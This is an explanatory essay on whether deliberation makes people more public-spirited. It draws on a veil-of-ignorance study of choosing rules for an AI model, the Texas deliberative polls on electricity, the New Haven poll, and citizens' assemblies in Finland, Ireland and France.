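If Miller is right, a homeowner who opposes a flood tax because she thinks it is wasteful may say that she can't afford it, since that seems a more normal reason. Once she notices her neighbours talking about the public good, she might start doing so too, even though her public-spirit weight, γ, hasn't changed. If Weeden and Kurzban are right, she may have given public-spirited reasons from the start, and her self-interest would show only in what she supports. The reasons people give before a discussion are therefore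 an unreliable measure of how selfish they are.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant without knowing who benefits

An experiment can show the effect of self-interest more directly by controlling what people know about their own position. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, race, talents or generation.

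Weidinger and colleagues applied it to AI in their tree-harvesting game. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom online and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant received one of the four fields at random and expected a bonus of up to £1.50 depending on the harvest. Most participants believed that three other people held the other fields, but these players were computer programs.

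Participants chose whether the assistant would help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, knowing that nobody else in the group would find out who had chosen. If it was set to collect as many trees as possible, the assistant worked in the richer fields, where it could collect more. The control group knew their fields before they chose, while participants behind the veil of ignorance found out afterwards.

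Most of the results are odds ratios. If 75% of one group and 50% of another choose a rule, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference.

| Study | People analysed | Version of the game | Choosing to help the worst-off | Keeping a rule that no longer helps them | Mentioning fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 209 | Described in text and charts | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
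| 2 | 776 | Same as study 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 707 | Played in real time | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 5 | 196 | Rules called only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference | 2.4 |

*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) charts the percentages. According to the chart's written description, almost 75% of participants behind the veil and almost 25% of the control group chose to help the worst-off. But the control group's bar is also described as about half as tall as the other, so the 25% is uncertain. Shares of 75% and 25% would give an odds ratio of 9, close to the first study's result, but the two largest studies found much smaller effects. If 75% of participants behind the veil in study 2 also chose to help the worst-off, that study's odds ratio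 would imply roughly 54% in the control group.

Participants who knew their field tended to choose whichever rule helped them, much as laboratory players given a rich position start by choosing inequality. They also talked more about personal benefit when they explained their choice, while those behind the veil, who did not know which field was coming, more often mentioned fairness. One of them gave this uncertainty as the reason: "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

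Self-interest had a clear effect in the game, although the bonus was small. This fits fairly well with Sears and Funk's findings on taxes. Participants could see exactly which rule would help them, and their choice determined the outcome, whereas one person's survey answer has almost no effect on policy.

### What the veil changes

The veil makes selfish people choose as if they cared about everyone equally, but it doesn't necessarily make them care more. Suppose the assistant can add 6 trees to each of the two richer fields or 2 trees to each of the two poorer ones. The average gain per field is 3 trees under the first rule and 1 under the second. A selfish player who is equally likely to get any field expects those same gains for herself, so she values the rules in the same way whether her γ is 0 or 1.

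In this example, γ alone would lead everyone behind the veil to choose the rule that collects the most trees. Most of the real participants chose to help the worst-off, so they must have cared about something else, such as sharing the trees more evenly or avoiding a very poor harvest themselves. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness mattered more than caution, because mentions of fairness predicted people's choices better than their attitudes to risk did. But in study 4, participants behind the veil still tended to help the worst-off even though they knew the other players were bots, so they can't have done this to benefit other people in the game. They may have been cautious, or in the habit of choosing what sounds fair.

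The wording may also have mattered. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with the letters A and B, they no longer found a clear effect on people's choices. This study was the smallest of the five, so it could have missed a modest effect.

In study 2, people who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil were 36 points more likely than the control group to keep that rule once it stopped helping them. Some of this gap could come from differences in who chose the rule. Suppose 30 of every 100 people always want to help the worst-off, and the other 70 follow their own interests. If all 100 know they have poor fields, they all choose the rule, but only 30% keep it when they move to rich fields. Behind the veil, perhaps 60 choose it, the 30 committed people and 30 cautious ones, and 50% keep it after the move. The gap in this example is 20 points, even though the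 veil hasn't changed anyone's values. The real gap was larger, so the veil may also have made some people more committed to the rule.

Being in the veil group didn't make people more likely to keep whatever they had chosen. Among those who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible and would now be worse off under that choice, 29% of the veil group kept it, compared with 33% of the control group. The second choice was also hypothetical, so keeping the first one cost nobody any money.

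Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that the work was a proof of concept and that choosing principles for AI would still require democratic processes. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with new human participants since. The original studies also offered only two rules. In earlier experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, many people behind a veil preferred a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum income and then maximised the average.

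### Using the veil as a benchmark

The veil removes the influence of people's own positions without any discussion, so researchers can use it to judge how much discussion achieves. Players behind the veil choose before they know their fields, so there should be no gap between the choices of those who get poor fields and those who get rich ones. Suppose that without the veil, 90% of players with poor fields and 30% of those with rich fields want to help the worst-off before a discussion, a gap of 60 points. If the figures afterwards are 80% and 50%, the gap has fallen to 30 points, and discussion has removed half of the influence of position.

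It also matters which rule people choose. If support fell to 20% among both rich and poor players, position would no longer affect support, but the group would have rejected the rule that most people chose behind the veil. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reports that people behind a veil have different preferences from people deciding as a social planner. Someone behind a veil may want protection against her own bad luck, while a planner decides what other people should get.

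People can become less selfish and still disagree more about what is fair. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises a laboratory experiment in which some participants stated their moral views from behind a veil. Doing so made them less selfish, but it also pushed their judgments of fairness further apart, in line with the ideals they already held.

The benchmark's main limitation is that real respondents know who they are. A homeowner on a hill can't forget where she lives, but she can imagine not knowing. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine not knowing whether they were young or old, and then to say how hospitals should allocate scarce ventilators. This reversed older people's opposition to giving younger patients priority. An exercise like this takes much less time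 than a weekend of discussion, and organisers could include it in one. Weidinger, McKee and Gabriel told Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, that they had a similar aim of helping people deliberate more impartially about values for AI.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) points out, however, that a wealthy person who reasons behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. She may not know what it is like to miss a rent payment, and the exercise won't teach her, though a tenant in a discussion group could. The paper suggests that large language models change this problem, but *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents' judgments of fairness differed from the students'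 and varied with the model and language the researchers used.

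## Deliberative polls: do people accept costs for the benefit of others?

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities in Texas held deliberative polls that asked customers, before and after deliberating, whether they would accept a personal cost for a public benefit by paying a few dollars more on their electricity bills for cleaner air in their city. Many more said they would afterwards. James Fishkin, who invented the method, and his collaborator Robert Luskin have co-written two explanations. In 1999 they suggested that participants had learned how little some of the benefits would cost, and in 2020 they argued that participants had become more public-spirited.

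### The Texas electricity polls

The utilities were regulated monopolies, and Texas required them to consider customers' preferences when they planned new supply. Some had tried focus groups, whose members knew little about electricity, and public meetings, which mainly attracted people with a lot at stake. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes the deliberative polls that followed. Interviewers telephoned a random sample in each service area and offered people $150 to $200 to attend a weekend of discussion. Committees of consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users agreed on the briefing material. The discussion groups had 12 to 20 members, and participants filled in the final questionnaire by themselves.

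About 200 people attended each poll. On average, 43% of the people selected gave an interview and 18% of those interviewed attended, an overall response rate of just under 8%. Although that rate is low, the people who attended had started with much the same attitudes to paying as those who did not. The two groups differed significantly on 7% of the questions about willingness to pay, only slightly more than the 5% expected by chance.

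None of the eight polls had a control group. Luskin and Fishkin's team argue that this matters little, because not much happened in Texas electricity policy between the two surveys that could have changed people's minds. They also point out that 231 experts spoke at the events, most of them at only one, and that the results were similar throughout, so a few charismatic speakers probably didn't cause the changes. But all eight events used the same format, so we can't tell from them which part of it had the effect.

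Across the polls, the share of participants willing to pay extra for purposes such as wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Yet fewer people thought renewable energy should be the utility's top priority after learning that using it on a large scale would be very expensive at the time and might make supplies less reliable. More wanted some renewable energy in the mix, and many made energy efficiency their first choice instead.

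The rise from 52% to 84% is also the most striking of many results about payment. The polls included 60 questions about willingness to pay, and answers changed significantly on only 28% of them, a smaller share than for any other type of question. Some of the 60 were about fossil fuels and imported power, and the typical participant offered to pay nothing for these before or after deliberating.

The highest offers came from Houston. Environmental Defense Fund's *Clean Energy for the Energy Capital of the United States*, a press release from an advocacy group, reports that the median offer rose from nothing to $6.50 a month for renewable energy and to $3 for energy efficiency. Customers put their average bill at $87.50 a month in winter and $165 in summer, so $6.50 would have added about 7% in winter or 4% in summer. The share who considered low cost the most important goal fell from 42% to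 33%, while the share who chose protecting the environment rose from 23% to 30%. According to a release from the University of Texas at Austin, where Fishkin then worked, support for using more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%.

### The case for public spirit

In data from seven of the Texas service areas, Wang and colleagues found that participants became more willing to pay for renewable energy, conservation and meeting everyone's basic needs. They argue that this pattern points to greater public-spiritedness. The questionnaires were confidential, so participants had little reason to try to impress their group. The first survey was by telephone, and people usually give more flattering answers to an interviewer than on a form, so the switch to a written questionnaire should, if anything, have hidden some of the increase.

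The results on basic needs are the most useful here because a middle-income customer who pays more so that poor households can keep their electricity on gets little in return, whereas clean air also benefits the person who pays for it. The 1999 report gives detailed figures for the first three polls, in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport. This table shows how much the average rating of each goal changed, on a 0-to-10 scale of importance.

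| Goal | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting everyone's basic needs | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Meeting basic needs even if it is expensive | +0.67 | +0.84 | +0.70 |
| Treating low-income customers fairly | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reducing pollution | +0.39 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reducing pollution even if it is expensive | +1.08 | +0.75 | +0.73 |
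| Using the cheapest fuel | −1.08 | −1.38 | −1.37 |
| Preserving fuels for the future | −0.40 | −0.65 | −0.59 |

Participants became more willing to accept an expense to meet poor people's needs and reduce pollution, though their views on whether these goals matter barely changed. In Corpus Christi before the weekend, the average rating for meeting basic needs was 2.2 points lower when the question mentioned expense. After the weekend, the gap was 1.5 points. A rise in γ, the weight people give to the average benefit to everyone, would produce this pattern.

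A change in what people understood by "expensive" would also raise the ratings. If the word suggested an extra $30 a month before the briefing and $3 after it, people could give higher ratings without caring any more about others. Participants in Abilene and Shreveport also became more likely to think that poor customers pay too much. Someone who learns that her neighbours are worse off than she thought will want to do more for them even if her γ stays the same.

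The lower rating for preserving fuels doesn't fit the public-spirit explanation well, because a public-spirited person should care about future customers too. But participants may have concluded that fuel wasn't running out.

It would help to know who changed their minds about basic needs, because well-off customers who did were accepting a cost, while poor customers may have been looking after themselves. Luskin and Fishkin's team checked whether income, renting, receiving government assistance or the size of a household's bill predicted changes on six other policy topics, and found that such characteristics explained very little. They didn't report the same analysis for basic needs.

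Other evidence from Texas suggests that values changed less than choices did. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) found that participants' ratings of general goals mostly changed a little, while their choices between energy sources changed a lot. Two of the co-authors had helped to stage the polls. They had expected this result because they thought people bring their values with them and learn how to apply them. The 1999 report classified the questions differently and found statistically significant changes on half of its 18 questions about values, although with 200 participants a fairly small change can be significant. In *Report on the Deliberative Poll on "Vermont's Energy Future"*, Luskin, Crow and colleagues also expected values to change little, and they mostly did.

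### What if people just learned the price?

Luskin and colleagues noted in their 1999 report that many of the people who became willing to pay weren't offering much. The researchers guessed that participants had learned that a couple of dollars a month from each customer would buy much of what they already wanted.

The formula for γ shows how this could work. Suppose cleaner power is worth $2 a month to a customer herself and $8 to the average customer, and her γ is 0.5. If every customer must pay the same charge *p*, she values the scheme at

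0.5 × (2 − *p*) + 0.5 × (8 − *p*) = 5 − *p*

She will therefore accept any charge up to $5. At home she assumes that wind power would cost $30 a month, which makes the scheme worth −$25 to her, so she refuses. She then reads in the briefing that a useful amount would cost $2. The scheme is now worth $3 to her, so she accepts, although her γ is still 0.5.

The utilities asked people how much they would pay, though, and a careful respondent would have said $5 both times. So the price explanation also requires that people who expect wind power to cost $30 say "nothing" because $5 doesn't seem enough to achieve anything. That is plausible for people answering a telephone survey on a subject they have hardly thought about. But none of the knowledge questions listed in the 1999 report was about the cost of renewable power. They covered topics such as which agency regulates electricity rates and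 which fuel causes the most emissions. Participants learned a lot about electricity, but these questions can't show whether they learned the price.

The strongest evidence for the price explanation is that high offers fell. Lehr and colleagues found that people who had offered a lot before the event tended to lower their offers, while those who had offered little or nothing tended to raise them. Zarnikau (2003), in *Consumer demand for 'green power' and energy efficiency*, reports that more participants would pay a modest premium after the Texas polls, but that the average premium fell because a few very high offers became more reasonable. For example, if five people offer $0, $0, $0, $5 and $45 before a discussion, two will pay something and the average is $10. If they offer $2, $2, $3, $5 and $8 afterwards, all five will pay, but the average is $4.

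At first sight, this looks like a refutation of the public-spirit explanation, since people who have become more generous shouldn't lower their offers. But offers can move toward the middle when γ rises, as long as everyone has to pay the same charge. The most that a customer will accept is

(1 − γ) × (benefit to her) + γ × (average benefit)

Suppose three customers would get monthly benefits of $0, $2 and $10 from cleaner power, an average of $4. If all three are selfish, those amounts are also the most they will pay. If γ rises to 0.5 for all three, their limits become $2, $3 and $7. The limit falls for the customer who gains the most because she now takes into account that the others would pay as much as she does and benefit less. The share willing to pay something rises from two thirds to everyone, and the median limit rises from $2 to $3, although no one has learned anything about prices.

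However, the average limit is $4 in both cases. In this model, the average can't fall if γ rises equally for everyone and their beliefs stay the same, so something else must explain at least part of the change Zarnikau found. Learning the price is a plausible explanation. Someone who offered $45 because she thought wind power cost that much has no reason to keep offering it once she hears that $2 is enough. Some of the very high offers may also have been careless answers. γ could have risen too, but we can't tell by how much from the Texas figures.

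An experiment that Dietz, Stern and Dan published in *Land Economics* in 2009 presents a similar puzzle. Discussion did not change people's average willingness to pay for cuts in carbon emissions, but it changed the considerations they used in deciding. The constant average could mean that discussion has no effect on generosity, but the formula also predicts this result if people give more weight to everyone's benefit and assume that everyone will pay. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the people who stand to gain a lot with those who stand to gain little.

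Researchers could improve the survey by stating specific prices. Before and after the event, they could ask people whether they would pay $2 a month for a stated amount of wind power, then ask about $5 and $10. Learning the true cost would then be less likely to change the answers, although learning about the benefits still could.

### Paying together and paying alone

Even a selfish customer can have a good reason to support a charge that everyone pays. Suppose cleaner air is worth $3 a month to her and would cost each customer $2 a month. If everyone pays, she gains $1. If she alone volunteers to pay, she loses $2 and the air is not noticeably cleaner. Her support for the general charge is therefore only weak evidence that she cares about others, and a voluntary payment would be much stronger evidence.

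Participants in Texas understood this difference. Lehr and colleagues observed group discussions in which customers remarked that a small increase in everyone's rates would pay for much more renewable energy than volunteers could. Four utilities asked who should bear the cost, and large shares of participants favoured spreading it across all customers, both before and after the event. People on lower incomes more often wanted only volunteers to pay, as one would expect if self-interest affected the answers. After discussion, support for charging only volunteers fell in every income group, including those least able to afford a higher bill. This is modest evidence of a real shift, though participants had also just heard how small the increase would be.

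Lehr and colleagues warn against treating the offers as what people would actually pay, because customers generally spend less on green power than they tell surveys they will. The closest case to a real bill was in Corpus Christi, where the utility planned to charge each customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a new wind farm. After some people challenged the plan, the utility described the charge to the poll's participants and asked for their opinion. This was more than a year after the poll, and they were no longer in discussion groups. They found the charge acceptable and thought the company might do even more. But 50 cents is a small fraction of the amounts people had offered in most of the polls.

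Participants in Texas had more reason than most survey respondents to take the questions seriously, because those who said they were willing to pay more might actually have to. The utilities were paying for the results, and members of the state's Public Utility Commission came to most of the events. Large investments in wind power followed, and in 1999 the legislature required electricity retailers to get some of their supply from renewable sources.

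As late as 2020, Wang and colleagues described public-spiritedness as the least examined of deliberation's most important effects. The Texas polls still seem to be the main source of evidence on whether people accept personal costs. Involve mentions a Chinese deliberative poll whose participants chose infrastructure projects that would serve the wider community, but choosing how to spend a public budget doesn't require anyone to give up their own money.

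### New Haven: what the discussion itself added

The Texas polls couldn't separate the effects of the discussions from those of everything else that happened between the two surveys. Researchers found a way to do this in a March 2002 poll in New Haven, Connecticut, which Farrar, Fishkin, Luskin and colleagues (2010) describe in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*. The poll brought together 133 people from New Haven and nearby towns to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of the tax revenue from new businesses.

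The researchers randomly assigned participants to 16 small groups. Half of the groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire at the beginning, at Saturday lunchtime and at the end. By lunchtime, all participants had received the same briefing material, met their group and spent a morning deliberating, but only half had deliberated about tax sharing. If the two halves' views on tax sharing had changed differently by then, the session on it was the likely cause.

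Farrar and colleagues measured these views on a scale from −1 (keep all the revenue in one's own town) to 1 (share it through voluntary agreements or state incentives).

| Groups | First interview | After the first session | End of the weekend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

The groups that had discussed tax sharing moved by 0.31, and the others hardly moved until they discussed it in the afternoon. The briefing material sent to their homes had evidently done little by itself. This is good evidence that reading a briefing achieves less than attending an event, at least on this topic.

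By contrast, support for airport expansion fell by 0.17 in groups that had discussed it and by 0.09 in the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the change seems to have happened before the weekend. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and only seven that mentioned tax sharing, so Farrar and colleagues think people had largely made up their minds about the airport already.

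Each session included both small-group talk and questions to experts, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. It also didn't separate the effect of discussion from that of learning. By lunchtime, the share of correct answers to two questions about tax sharing had risen by 40 percentage points in the groups that had discussed it and by 6 points in the others. Group pressure could also have contributed. *Deliberative Distortions* examines that possibility across 21 polls.

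The Yale Daily News reported that only 8% of participants knew at the start that Connecticut law allows towns to share tax revenue, and 69% knew it at the end. Over the same period, agreement that one's own town should keep all revenue from new businesses fell from 80% to 42%. Someone who thinks sharing is illegal may well prefer local control because she sees no alternative.

### Did richer towns vote against their own interest?

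Sharing revenue according to need would cost some towns money and benefit others, so the New Haven poll could have provided the kind of test that was missing in Texas. Farrar and colleagues report that the views of residents of New Haven and the surrounding towns moved in the same direction and by the same amount. If the city stood to gain at the suburbs' expense, and people had merely worked out what was good for their own town, one would expect the two groups' views to have moved apart.

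But the suburbs weren't all rich, and the study doesn't break down its results by town wealth. Residents of a wealthy suburb might have resisted sharing while those of a poorer one supported it, and their responses would cancel out in the suburban average. So the study can't show whether people in richer towns moved against their own interest.

The kind of sharing people supported also matters. At the start, state incentives for sharing would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote, but by the end a voluntary agreement between towns would have. A wealthy town can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, or sign one that costs it very little. Participants' preference for voluntary sharing and incentives over compulsory sharing also grew, and only under compulsory sharing would a town certainly have to pay. They may have been looking for an arrangement that everyone could accept,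 but their answers don't show that they would accept one that cost them a lot.

In a footnote, Farrar and colleagues propose a test that would have helped distinguish two possible effects of discussion. If discussion helps people see more clearly which policy serves their existing interests and values, background characteristics such as income should predict their opinions better afterwards than before. If it turns people toward a wider public interest instead, those characteristics should predict their opinions less well.

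Suppose a poll includes equal numbers of residents from towns that would pay under a sharing plan and towns that would gain. Before the discussion, 30% of the first group and 50% of the second support sharing. If support afterwards is 40% and 80%, the average has risen from 40% to 60%, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 40, and people have probably learned what they stand to gain or lose. If support is instead 58% and 62%, the average is also 60%, but the gap is only 4 points, which would be much better evidence of a rise in γ. Reports of deliberative polls commonly give only the average.

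### Patterns across many polls

If deliberation generally makes people more public-spirited, their answers should move in a recognisable direction on many topics. Gastil and colleagues, who weren't among the method's inventors, looked for such a pattern in 65 survey statements. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed various values, such as equality as opposed to hierarchy. The researchers then checked whether agreement rose more for statements that expressed a value strongly, recording a rise from 36% to 51%, for instance, as +15.

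The correlations were weak: 0.21 for cosmopolitan statements, which favour cooperation across borders, 0.17 for egalitarian ones and 0.11 for collectivist ones. Even the largest accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much opinions changed. The collectivist correlation is also less reliable than the paper suggests. The paper reports a 9% probability that chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, but with 65 statements the probability should be about 19%.

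The researchers found no sign of a general shift toward liberal positions or toward sustainability, the value closest to the subject of the Texas polls. They also tried to rate statements for compassion, which is closer to public spirit, but their coders couldn't agree on which statements expressed it.

Among the 25 statements of fact, such as that free trade creates jobs, the correlations were 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Statements of opinion and policy recommendations showed no clear trend, but there were only about 20 of each, too few to detect anything but a large effect. This pattern fits better with people changing their beliefs about how the world works than with people caring more about others.

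Another problem is that Fishkin's centre had published only the statements on which opinion changed significantly. Suppose polls include 100 egalitarian statements, and agreement rises significantly on 12, falls significantly on 8 and stays about the same on 80. A researcher who sees only those 20 will find that opinion moved toward equality on 60% of them, but won't know that discussion made no clear difference on the other 80.

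Selecting statements in this way also exaggerates the size of changes. If discussion raises agreement by 4 points on every statement, and random error adds or subtracts a few points each time, only statements where the error happens to be upward will show a rise of, say, 8 points and pass the test for significance. The published rises will then be about twice the real effect. About 5 in every 100 statements that discussion doesn't affect will also pass by chance at the usual threshold.

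## Citizens' assemblies and juries: empathy, outsiders and future generations

The people in New Haven who came to support sharing tax revenue had just spent a weekend with residents of the other towns. Citizens' assemblies often have to consider people their members haven't met, such as immigrants or future generations. Concern for absent people is a harder test of public spirit because it requires more than loyalty (the *social identity effect*) to one's own discussion group.

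An assembly could raise its members' public-spirit weight, γ, or it could widen the set of people they count as "everyone". Suppose a flood barrier would cost each of a town's 100 current residents 1 and save each of the 100 people living there in 2090 3 units. A resident with γ = 0.6 who counts only current residents sees an average loss of 1, so she values the barrier at −1. If she also counts the later residents, the average becomes a gain of (300 − 100)/200 = 1, and she values the barrier at 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. She now supports it, although her γ has not changed.

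### Empathy toward immigrants

*Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2017) tested whether discussion makes people more willing to consider immigrants' views. In 2012 the researchers surveyed people in the region of Turku, Finland, left out those with moderate opinions, and divided the rest into supporters and opponents of immigration. Then 207 people heard a short factual briefing and talked in small groups for about four hours. Some groups contained only one camp and others had equal numbers from both. A control group of 369 volunteers only filled in the surveys.

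The researchers measured two kinds of empathy on scales from 0 to 1. For general empathy, they asked, for example, whether people try to imagine themselves in someone's position before judging them, and the answers didn't change. They also asked how much weight the Finnish immigration debate should give to immigrants' perspectives. The average score on this second scale rose from 0.55 to 0.58 among participants and stayed the same in the control group.

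At the end, participants could tick a box to give €5 of their €90 payment to the Red Cross.

| Participants | Regard for immigrants' views, before | After | Gave €5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents, like-minded groups | 0.42 | 0.46 | 14 of 42 (33%) |
| Opponents, mixed groups | 0.39 | 0.47 | 10 of 44 (23%) |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | 0.67 | 0.71 | 43 of 76 (57%) |
| Supporters, mixed groups | 0.63 | 0.60 | 17 of 44 (39%) |

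The average rise of 0.03 is small. The average would rise that much if about one participant in four moved one step on one of the three questions, each of which had four possible answers. Opponents in mixed groups changed the most, but the difference between them and opponents in like-minded groups could easily be due to chance. Only men showed a clear increase.

Participants who became more willing to consider immigrants' views also tended to become more favourable to immigration, though the correlation was weak (0.18). The questions overlap, so it is hard to say which change caused the other. Someone who says the debate should mainly consider the viewpoint of Finns is expressing a political opinion as much as a lack of empathy. Grönlund and colleagues add that people might want to hear from immigrants for selfish reasons, such as reducing the risk of terrorism.

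The donations were real money, and participants chose whether to give on a questionnaire, without warning. People who already had a high regard for immigrants' views gave more often, but a rise in regard during the day didn't predict giving. Opponents in mixed groups had the largest rise and were the least likely to give. Supporters also gave less often after talking with opponents, although statistical tests give different answers about whether this difference could be due to chance. Grönlund and colleagues cite earlier research in which hearing opposing views made people less willing to act.

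The Red Cross isn't an immigrant charity, so someone could have become more sympathetic to immigrants and still have kept the €5. And because only attendees made this choice, it can't show whether attending made them more generous.

Emotional differences between participants also don't seem to explain whose views became more extreme and whose became more moderate. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found that the two groups in the same experiment had much the same emotional profile (*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*).

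### What Irish members said about one another

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 brought together 99 people over 11 weekends to discuss abortion, the ageing population, climate change and other topics. For *Seeing the Other Side*, Muradova (2020) interviewed 11 of them. Several thought hearing facts first and personal stories later had helped them understand people unlike themselves. One member recalled that older people from Catholic backgrounds had opposed abortion from the first day, but eventually decided the law had to change for others: "I will vote this way, even though this goes against my beliefs."

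If this recollection is accurate, these members made a judgment about the public good that went against their own convictions, though not against their financial interests. But it is one person's memory of what others said at the table, and we don't know how those members voted.

Muradova also surveyed 69 members during the last weekend. Those who rated themselves as good at seeing other people's points of view were more likely to say they had weighed arguments on both sides, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.28 for the two questions she used. But some people may rate themselves highly on everything, and 18 months of meetings could have affected both answers.

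Muradova tested the effect of discussion directly in a laboratory experiment on assisted dying with 127 people in the United Kingdom. She randomly assigned them to read a short article and discuss it for about an hour, only read it, or do neither. The discussion group reported the most reflection, about a third of a standard deviation more than the group that did neither, but with so few people the difference could have been due to chance. Most participants already supported legal assisted dying, so most of the discussions included little disagreement.

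Neither the survey nor the experiment measured whether empathy changed anyone's policy choices. In *Empathy and Political Reasoning* (2025), which adds evidence from Belgium and Chile, Muradova argues that empathy for the other side encourages people to reflect but doesn't always persuade them. A homeowner may understand how frightening a flood is for a family by the river and still vote against the flood tax. Researchers who find more empathy after discussion therefore can't assume that people will accept more costs.

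### Paying for people who don't exist yet

*For the Sake of the Future* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2021) mentions a further analysis of the Turku experiment in which having an immigrant in the group contributed to the shift in favour of immigration. Unlike immigrants, future generations can't join the discussion, so someone present has to think of their interests and care enough to raise them.

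The most direct evidence on costs comes from an experiment on American climate policy. MacKenzie and Caluwaerts (2021), in *Paying for the future*, asked 330 people to consider a higher federal gas tax and a tree-planting policy. Some discussed the policies with one another and others didn't. Those who did became more supportive of government action on the gas tax and more willing to pay a higher tax themselves.

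This study has a comparison group, which the Texas polls lacked. Self-interest is also a weaker explanation here than it was for clean air in Texas, because much of the benefit from slowing climate change goes to people in other countries or later generations. But participants only stated their willingness to pay a tax that everyone would pay, and they didn't actually have to pay it. We also can't tell from the comparison whether good arguments or the wish to fit in made the difference.

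People may not need discussion to start giving more weight to future generations. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present with people in the future* (2024) describes a study in which just thinking about future generations made women, but not men, more willing to make sacrifices for them. In Turku, only men changed, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. To find out what discussion adds, researchers would need to compare it with solitary reflection on the same future people.

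Japanese researchers have run "future design" workshops in which some participants speak throughout as people who will live in the town decades from now. Kulha and colleagues report that in the town of Yahaba, groups that did this set markedly different goals for the town from groups that didn't, and that a later study had similar results.

That makes future design a promising way to get neglected interests discussed, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. People can argue well for interests they don't care about, as a lawyer can for a client. Researchers could test whether values changed by asking participants, after they leave the role, how much of their own money they would give up for the goals they argued for.

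### An assembly planning for 2050

Kulha and colleagues borrowed from the Japanese method in 2020 for an online citizens' assembly in Satakunta, a region in south-west Finland that was planning for 2050. They randomly divided 55 participants into ten groups. Five groups began with a recorded exercise in imagining themselves in their home surroundings in 2050, at their current age. Organisers also encouraged these groups to keep the people of 2050 in mind while they talked. The other five had an ordinary discussion.

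This table shows the average answers of all participants, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should planners think mainly of future residents? | 0.57 | +0.08 |
| Should today's voters accept a lower standard of living if needed? | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Would you pay more tax to help future generations? | 0.29 | +0.02 |
| Should flood protection favour the next generation over this one? | 0.42 | −0.02 |

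The change shrank as the questions came closer to a specific sacrifice. Only the first change is clearly larger than chance would produce, though the two questions about sacrifice show a significant rise when combined. The assembly had no control group, so reading the background document or answering the same questions twice might explain some of the changes.

The flood question is a flawed test of concern for future generations. Participants chose between preventing 20 destructive floods in this generation and 10 in the next, 10 and 20, or none and 30. Every option prevents 30 floods, so a person who cared equally about both generations would have no reason to prefer any of them. Only someone who valued future people more than living ones would prefer the last option. A better question might offer a choice between preventing 15 floods now and 5 later, or 5 now and 25 later. Choosing the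 second option would mean giving up some protection today for a larger total benefit.

### France's climate convention

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a useful case because its members considered measures that would affect their own daily lives. President Macron set it up after the Yellow Vest protests, and it met over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020. Its task was to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels "in a spirit of social justice". According to *Deliberating on Climate Action*, members approved 149 measures, and Macron promised to follow 146 of them.

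One measure would have lowered the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour. Nearly everyone who drives on motorways would lose some time, so members who voted for it were often voting to lose a little time themselves, though they would also save fuel. In *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (2021), Fabre, Apouey and colleagues report that 59.7% of votes cast favoured the limit, well below the support for other measures.

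The wider public opposed the speed limit. Fabre and colleagues surveyed two samples of about 1,000 French people and found majority support for the other convention proposals they asked about, but not for this one. Vernaillen, writing for the campaign group Democracy International, describes a separate poll by the firm Odoxa in which the speed limit was also the exception.

A majority of members may have favoured the limit from the start, so this may not show that deliberation made them readier to accept a burden. Fabre and colleagues have answers from 28 members at both the first session and the fourth, three months later. Support for the limit in this group rose from 52% to 57%. Each member accounts for almost 4 percentage points, so one changing sides could explain most of that rise.

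Opinions on a carbon tax moved in the other direction. Among these members, the number strongly opposed rose from three to eight, while the number strongly in favor rose from one to two. We can't tell whether the new opponents were protecting their own budgets or worrying about poorer households, and the convention's instruction to consider social justice gave them an acceptable reason to oppose the tax in either case.

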